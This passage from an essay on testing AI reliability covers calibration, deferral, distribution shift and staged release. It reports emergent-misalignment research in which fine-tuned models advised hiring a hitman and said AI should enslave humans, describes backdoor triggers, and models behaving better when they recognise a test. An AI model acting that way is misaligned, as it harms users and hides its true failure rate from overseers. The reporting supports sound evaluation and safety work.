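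*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. This is presumably a 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so a manager shouldn't expect it to finish a week's work every time.

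Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Work inside companies may be harder still. Naam reports that AI models succeeded 80% of the time on in-house tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

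Part of this gap arises because METR measures the length of a task by timing people who are new to the project. Naam notes that a specialist could be up to ten times faster, which would leave a gap of three or four times. The messiness of real work could plausibly explain the rest. METR's hours are therefore not directly comparable with those of a user who knows her own work well.

A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task had a 50% chance of success, the chance of six successes in a row on a random task of this length would be about 34%, compared with under 2% if every task were like that.

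### What a clean record supports

"Every time" here means six runs out of six. An agent that fails 39% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row, so six successes on a task only support the claim that the agent fails on it less than 39% of the time.

If a system fails each trial with probability q, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. When all n trials succeed, setting this chance equal to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. For n above about 30, the bound is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. So 30 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 10%, 300 support one below 1%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%.

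A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 300 trials supports only the claim that the rate is below 1.6%, rather than 1%.

The trials have to be independent. Suppose a tester runs 30 tasks ten times each and sees no failures. If the system's failures tend to recur on the same tasks, the 300 runs count for little more than 30 separate trials, and she can claim only that the failure rate is below about 10%. She would need to test new tasks to learn how many others the system might fail, because repeating a task only measures how consistent the system is on that task.

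The rule also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the trials. After 300 good summaries of contracts in English, a law firm has evidence about how well the system will summarize the next English contract from the same kind of client, but not about how well it will summarize contracts in Portuguese.

Even a failure rate of 1% may be too high for heavy use. At that rate, someone who makes 50 requests a day will see at least one failure on about two days in five. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, she would need 3,000 trials without a failure, which would take 500 hours if each answer takes ten minutes to check. Having the system pass its doubtful cases to a person would often take less work, provided it can identify them.

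### Choosing which answers to accept

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise defers to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold usually raises both, and a risk-coverage curve plots one against the other.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and states its confidence in each answer: 99% for 400 of them, 90% for 300, 70% for 200 and 50% for 100. If it is well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right, it gets 856 questions right. The last column assumes that a wrong answer costs $50 and that a person can answer any question correctly for $10.

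| Answer if confidence is at least | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | $6,200 |
| 90% | 70% | 34 | 4.9% | $4,700 |
| 70% | 90% | 94 | 10.4% | $5,700 |
| 50% | 100% | 144 | 14.4% | $7,200 |

The cheapest choice is to accept answers with confidence of 90% or more. Accepting an answer saves $10 but risks losing $50, so it saves money on average only if the chance of an error is below 20%.

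Calibration isn't enough to make deferral work. A second system might also get 856 questions right but state 85.6% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to check, and if she accepts a random 40% of them, the risk is still 14.4%. The system lacks discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its AUC, the measure used earlier to compare programs that predict people's beliefs, is 0.5, the same as guessing, while the first system's is 0.83.

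A third system might rank its answers as the first does but state confidences of 100%, 99%, 98% and 97%. Its risk-coverage curve is the same as the first system's, because the curve depends only on the ranking. But a user who takes the numbers literally and accepts every answer at 98% or above will expect an error rate of at most 2% and get 10.4%. She can fix this by checking a sample of past answers and choosing the threshold from the results, whereas no choice of threshold can help the second system's user.

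Rabanser and colleagues measured both properties in agents. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. On tasks like GAIA's, users could therefore better estimate how many tasks would fail, but not which ones. The researchers asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, so these ratings could help a user decide whether to check a result, but not whether to delegate the task.

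Faults in a benchmark distort measured calibration too. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gets the right answer looks overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved in almost all the agents, mostly because calibration improved.

The paper's overall measure of predictability is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The first system above scores 0.90 and the second 0.88, although only the first helps a user decide what to check. A system that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence would score higher than both, at 0.95. The score therefore rises with accuracy even when stated confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures, which undermines the claim that the paper's measures are independent of accuracy. A risk-coverage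 curve would be more useful to a user.

### Unfamiliar and unanswerable questions

Users normally choose a confidence threshold by looking at familiar cases, and it may not work on others. Suppose a hospital accepts a diagnostic system's answers when its confidence is at least 99%, because 99% of those answers have been right. At a new hospital, the system might be that confident just as often, but only 90% of those answers might be right. Staff could not tell from the system's confidence that the error rate had risen from 1% to 10%.

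Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of how well methods for estimating a classifier's confidence work under distribution shift. Calibration worsened with every method as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data didn't guarantee good calibration on shifted data. Rescaling a model's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar examples, a common remedy, worked poorly under shift. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better, probably because their predictions tend to differ on unfamiliar cases, which lowers the average confidence. The classifiers were far simpler than today's language models, so the results are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how current systems behave.

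Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on their benchmark *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets that include questions on which a system should abstain, meaning decline to give a definite answer. Some of these questions have unknown answers, some leave out necessary information, and others rest on false premises, as "Who was the first person to walk on Mars?" would.

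Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in math and science, which this training covers. This may be because the training normally uses problems that have answers, so models get little practice in recognizing ones that don't. Instruction training similarly made models avoid fewer questions in the 2024 *Nature* study of errors on easy questions.

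*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) suggests that models often have the information they need to abstain. In its experiments, reasoning models internally registered whether a problem was solvable, but did not abstain when it wasn't. If so, better training or prompting could help without making the models more knowledgeable, and the paper proposes a method for doing this. Both studies date from 2025, and the later improvement in calibration doesn't show that abstention has improved too, because a model can estimate its chances of success well on solvable tasks and still answer a question about Mars that it should reject.

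A test of abstention also needs answerable questions, since a system that always abstains would make no mistakes on the unanswerable ones. A good approach is to pair each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one. For example, "How long will 240 km take at 80 km an hour?" has an answer, but "How long will 240 km take?" doesn't. Such pairs distinguish a system that detects the missing speed, and so abstains only on the second question, from one that has learned to avoid the topic and abstains on both.

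To test deferral under shift, researchers can choose a threshold on familiar cases, keep it fixed, and measure coverage and risk on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the system answers 40% of familiar cases (its coverage) and 1% of those answers are wrong (its risk). If coverage falls to 15% on unfamiliar cases and risk stays at 1%, the system is less useful there, but its user can still trust its answers. If coverage stays at 40% and risk rises to 10%, the user will accept as many answers as before, but ten times as many will be wrong.

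## What test results can support about cases nobody tested

How often a system fails in use depends on how well it handles familiar cases, how well it handles unfamiliar ones, and how many of each people give it. If q is the share of unfamiliar cases, the overall failure rate is

(1 − q) e_familiar + q e_unfamiliar,

where each e is the error rate on that kind of case. Suppose a law firm's system gets 1% of familiar contracts wrong and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and 5% of the firm's contracts are unfamiliar. The overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or 2.95%, and about two-thirds of the failures come from the unfamiliar contracts. Halving the error rate on familiar contracts would lower the total only to about 2.5%, while halving it on unfamiliar ones would lower it to 1.95%.

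The firm can measure the 1% as precisely as it likes by checking more familiar contracts, but it learns nothing about the 40% that way. If the firm knew only that 5% of its contracts were unfamiliar, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%. If the unfamiliar share might be as high as 20%, the overall rate could be as high as 20.8%.

A random sample of the firm's actual contracts would estimate the overall error rate directly. But a sample of 300 would contain only about 15 unfamiliar contracts, and if the system got six of them wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on such contracts would run from 16% to 68%. The overall estimate also holds only while the mix of work stays the same, and lawyers who come to trust the system will probably give it stranger contracts.

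The firm can use a method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good to estimate what share of its future requests will be of a new kind. It sorts its past requests into kinds and counts the kinds that appear only once. If there are 30 of these among 1,000 requests, about 3% of future requests should be of a kind not among the 1,000. The estimate depends on how finely the firm sorts its requests, and the method can't estimate how many of the new requests the system will get wrong.

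### A limit on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what a tester can infer about a classifier's error in a new domain without knowing the right answers there. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from the email of existing users and now has to work for a new one. Let h be the filter, S the old domain and T the new one. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, they proved that

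ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

- ε_T(h) is the filter's error rate in the new domain, which the tester wants to know.
- ε_S(h) is its error rate in the old domain, which an ordinary test measures.
- ½ d(S, T) reflects how different the two domains look to filters of this type. For any two such filters, the tester can compare how often they disagree on old email and on new email. This term is the largest difference that any pair shows.
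- λ is the lowest total error, adding the rates in both domains, that any single filter of this type could achieve.

For example, if the old error rate is 1%, the largest difference in disagreement is 8 percentage points, and λ is 3%, the new error rate is at most 12%.

A tester can estimate the disagreement term from unlabeled email, because checking whether two filters agree doesn't require knowing which is right. The tester can't estimate λ this way. Suppose newsletters make up 30% of everyone's email and the existing users all regard them as spam. Two new users, Anna and Tom, receive the same mix of email as the existing users, so the disagreement term is zero for both. Anna also regards newsletters as spam, and the filter gets about 1% of her email wrong. Tom wants to read them, and the filter gets about 30% of his wrong. Any single filter must misjudge each newsletter for either Tom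 or the existing users, so λ is at least 30% for Tom. However much unlabeled email the tester had, it wouldn't be enough to tell whether a new user was like Anna or like Tom.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating this last term usually requires at least some labeled data from the new domain. A tester with those labels could measure the filter's error there directly. The bound is therefore most useful for showing what people assume when they expect a skill to carry over, including that a single rule the system could have learned works in both domains.

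The bound rarely gives a useful number for a large neural network. The allowance for sampling error is

4 √((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

where m is the number of unlabeled examples from each domain, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that classifiers of this type could label in every possible way. With d at 1,000, m at 100,000 and δ at 5%, the allowance is about 2, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Large networks typically have a much higher VC dimension than 1,000.

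### Predicting accuracy without labels

Researchers have also developed practical methods for predicting a model's accuracy on unlabeled data. One of them, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses the model's confidence scores. Suppose a model gets 90% of familiar cases right, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of them. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 75% of the new cases, ATC predicts that it will get 75% of those right. Other methods base their predictions on how often several models agree.

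Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 out-of-distribution datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, and called the method effective if the rank correlation was above 0.7. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | What changed | Effective methods (of 10) | Correlation for ATC |
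|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage to images | 9 | 0.95 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 9 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial damage to images | 4 | 0.93 |
| FMoW | Years and regions | 4 | 0.96 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals | 2 | 0.30 |
| CheXpert | Patient group | 1 | 0.05 |
| iWildCam | Camera locations | 0 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | Sex of the person shown | 0 | 0.39 |

In tests by Yu and colleagues, nine methods worked on the natural shifts in NICO++ and only four on the artificial damage in ImageNet-C. These results don't fit neatly with their conclusion that current methods work for artificial damage but can't handle complicated natural shifts. Their explanation for NICO++ fits the theory better: new backgrounds change how the images look but hardly change which label is right for a given image. Methods that use only the inputs and the model's answers are most likely to work in such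 cases.

The ten methods do worst when a model is confidently wrong. In CelebA, the models had learned to associate blond hair with women, so they tended to be confident that blond men were not blond. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the average correlation across the methods was −0.25, so someone who used them to pick a model would have tended to pick a worse one.

The averages make the methods look somewhat weaker than they are. One method, MDE, had a correlation of −0.83 on CIFAR-10-C, where the other nine did well, which may only mean that its score runs in the opposite direction. But a high rank correlation isn't enough for a user, because a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still rank them perfectly. The results are also weak evidence about language models, since 27 of the 29 datasets consist of images.

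### Success on one unfamiliar test and failure on another

Testers who can't predict accuracy on new data often run one labeled out-of-distribution test and assume that success there will carry over to other unfamiliar cases. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues examined this assumption in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), using natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models on up to 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI, and tested them on that dataset and seven others.

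The table shows the average accuracy over three runs of the largest model in each of two families, after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples. Guessing would get 50%.

| Test set | OPT (30B) | OLMo2 (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
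| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT did no better than guessing on PAWS, where the two sentences in each pair share most of their words, but someone who tested it only on MNLI would conclude that it generalizes well. The choice of test also determines which model looks better, since OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail and trails by 20 on PAWS.

Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether success on two OOD sets rises and falls together during training. A simple correlation would be misleading, because a model that is getting better at the task in general will usually improve on both. They therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the effect of in-distribution accuracy:

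1. Save the model at several points during fine-tuning and measure its accuracy on every test set.
2. For each OOD set, fit a curve that predicts OOD accuracy from in-distribution accuracy.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual accuracy at each point. If the curves predict 70% on set A and 60% on set B, and the model gets 75% and 56%, the differences are +5 and −4.
4. Calculate the correlation between the differences for A and those for B.

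These correlations varied in sign and size with no clear trend. The same two test sets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models didn't show stronger correlations. If some general ability to handle unfamiliar cases were developing separately from in-distribution accuracy, most of the correlations should be positive.

This mixture may be partly due to chance. A model changes only a little between neighboring points in training, so the points aren't independent, and strong positive or negative correlations can arise by accident. The method also removes the differences in general quality that often help people choose between models. The accuracies in the table are more direct evidence that a single OOD test can mislead.

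Both kinds of evidence come from one task and from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test sets in pretraining, though their checks suggested that the models hadn't simply memorized them.

### Models that only look the same

Two models with the same design, training data and test score can still behave differently on unfamiliar cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If these models follow different rules, a test on that data can't show which rule a particular model has learned.

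To look for such differences, the researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the weaker copies probably got about 15% right and the stronger ones about 24%. A copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on damaged ones. This is compatible with accuracy on the line, because that pattern appears among models that differ widely in quality.

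The random starting point explains only a small part of the failure, because every copy lost more than 50 points on the pixelated images. The starting point's practical importance is clearer in another experiment, which tested ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data but markedly different calibration on a fifth. A clinic that used the same confidence threshold for both copies could get quite different error rates with the fifth type.

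D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in 100 versions of the language model BERT, which they trained to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. But the versions differed much more in how closely their associations of professions with men or women matched American employment figures, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

Some flaws in training data push every copy of a model toward the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so a model that ignored them would have scored lower there. When a training process is underspecified, by contrast, a model with a better rule can score just as well, so developers may be able to get one without losing accuracy on ordinary cases.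 They can train several copies and keep one that also does well on tests of unfamiliar cases, as long as they confirm the choice on fresh tests.

The same finding is another reason for users of a commercial model to repeat their tests of unfamiliar cases after an update, even if the model's benchmark scores haven't changed.

### Failures nobody thought to look for

All these methods require someone to decide which behavior to measure. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that few testers would have looked for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested that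 a user who was tired of her husband could hire a hitman, and it said that AI should enslave humans.

On a set of selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned (in conflict with human values), compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 but nearly zero for weaker models, so a developer who first tried the training data on a small, cheap model could have missed the problem. Because the researchers chose the questions, these rates don't measure how often the models would give harmful answers in ordinary use.

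In control experiments, Betley and colleagues trained some models on secure code and others on the same insecure code, but in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Neither had a similar effect. They suggest that the effect depends on the intention the training examples imply as well as the code. A model that learns to act like someone who secretly sabotages users' programs may also act like that person in other situations.

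This explanation came after the result and can make it seem obvious. According to Owain Evans, a team member quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, the team had asked researchers who didn't know the result to predict it, and those researchers didn't expect it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans called this "a little survey" and said he wasn't aware of any theory that would have predicted the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up, describes the result as highly unexpected, but it relies on the same survey. This evidence is enough to show that not everyone expected the result, but too limited to show how rare correct predictions would have been.

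The problem is easy to find once somebody thinks to ask the right questions. If 20% of answers are misaligned, 14 independent answers have a 96% chance of including at least one misaligned answer. But checking another 10,000 pieces of code would not have revealed the harmful advice.

Other forms of misalignment are harder to find. Some models that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers when the researchers asked them to reply in Python code, which resembled their training. The researchers also produced models that misbehaved only when the request contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it.

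### When a model recognizes a test

Signs that a request is a test could work like a trigger. Test questions are often tidier than real requests, come with all the necessary information and involve invented people or companies. A model that recognizes these signs may behave differently in tests than in use, whether or not anyone trained it to.

Suppose a model recognizes a share r of test cases and never fails on those, but fails on the others at its usual rate e. The test will then measure

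(1 − r) e.

If a model fails 2% of the time in use, but recognizes 90% of test cases as tests and never fails those, the measured failure rate is 0.2%. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.2% more precisely. If the model recognizes 270 of 300 trials as tests and fails none of the 300, the result supports only the bound that the rule of three gives for 30 trials.

The tester usually doesn't know r, so she can't correct for it. She can make tests harder to recognize by using real requests, with their missing details and irrelevant attachments. She can also compare the failure rate in tests with the failure rate on similar requests in actual use. A large gap would be a warning sign, though it could also mean that the test cases were easier.

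### Covering more kinds of case

Boglioni and colleagues recommend using several out-of-distribution test sets instead of one. This helps, but as with held-out hospitals, the number of different shifts limits the conclusion more than the number of questions does. If a system passes tests on ten shifts drawn at random from all those it might face, the results support only the claim that it would fail on fewer than 26% of them. Real test sets aren't drawn at random, because researchers choose shifts they know about and have data for.

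Testers can also get more information from each question by adjusting its difficulty to the model. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, search for questions that a model passes about half the time. They use the Rasch model, a form of item response theory, in which the chance of success is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))),

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If p is the chance of success, one attempt provides information about θ in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so an attempt at a well-matched question provides about 25 times as much information.

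The search starts from simple requests and adds features that make them harder, such as limits on length. It adds more when the model succeeds too easily and fewer when it usually fails. Nine reference models then attempt the questions, which puts all the questions on one scale of difficulty. In all four kinds of task that Wang and colleagues tried, stronger models tended to receive harder questions, with rank correlations from 0.90 to 0.97.

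Short adaptive tests can still be quite inaccurate. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a short test of whether the model resists pressure to agree with a user's false claims gave an ability estimate of 1.78, while the full set of questions gave 3.13. These estimates imply success rates of 50% and 79% on a question with a difficulty of 1.78. The model was more able than any of the nine reference models, so few questions matched its ability. Adding new questions raised the short test's estimate to 2.35.

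The 50% boundary is also far below the reliability most users need. Under the Rasch model, a 99% success rate requires a question 4.6 units easier than the language model's ability. Using the boundary to predict which questions will reach that rate assumes that success rises smoothly as questions get easier, but language models have failed on some very easy questions. The search also covers only the requests and added features that the researchers supply, so a search limited to coding requests would not have found harmful advice.

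A single scale also can't represent a model that is good at calculation but poor at judging what another person knows. In 2025, Lexin Zhou, who led the *Nature* study of errors on easy questions, and colleagues proposed ADeLe, a system that rates the demands of each question on 18 scales covering various kinds of reasoning and knowledge. A model's results on many rated questions give a profile of its abilities, which a program can compare with a new question's ratings to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues report that these predictions were better than those of programs that used the text of the questions directly, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

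This comes close to what a collaborator wants, a prediction about a particular request before she delegates it. Suppose a lawyer's question about a contract needs little specialist knowledge but a long chain of reasoning. She could learn from a profile that the model is weak at such chains, even if nobody had tested it on contracts. But the prediction depends on whether the 18 scales capture what makes the question hard for the model. A misspelling that confuses the model but not a person may not change any rating. A profile of abilities also can't predict harmful conduct like that of the models trained on insecure code, since those models were able to give good advice.

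### Learning from use

D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing and monitoring models in settings that accurately represent where they will be used. One way to do this is to release a system in stages, to a few users first and to more if it works well. Suppose a kind of failure occurs once in 10,000 requests. A test of 3,000 requests before release has a 26% chance of including one. A first stage with 100,000 requests will include about ten. If users or automatic checks detect a fifth of such failures, there is about an 86% chance of detecting at least one.

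With a limited number of human checks for monitoring, the law firm in the first example can estimate its overall failure rate most precisely by using about 21% of them on unfamiliar contracts, although these make up only 5% of its work. It should then weight the failure rates for familiar and unfamiliar contracts by each group's share of the work, because the raw failure rate among the checked answers would be too high. If the firm can't reliably tell which contracts are unfamiliar, it should check a random sample.

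The first users of a new system are often enthusiasts who know its weaknesses and forgive its mistakes. Later users may differ from them, so each stage of a release can bring new kinds of request. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring after each expansion and be able to withdraw the system quickly. Even then, staged release is a poor way to discover a failure that would be disastrous the first time it happened. For such failures, developers can limit what the system may do without a person's approval, which reduces the harm even if nobody predicted the failure.
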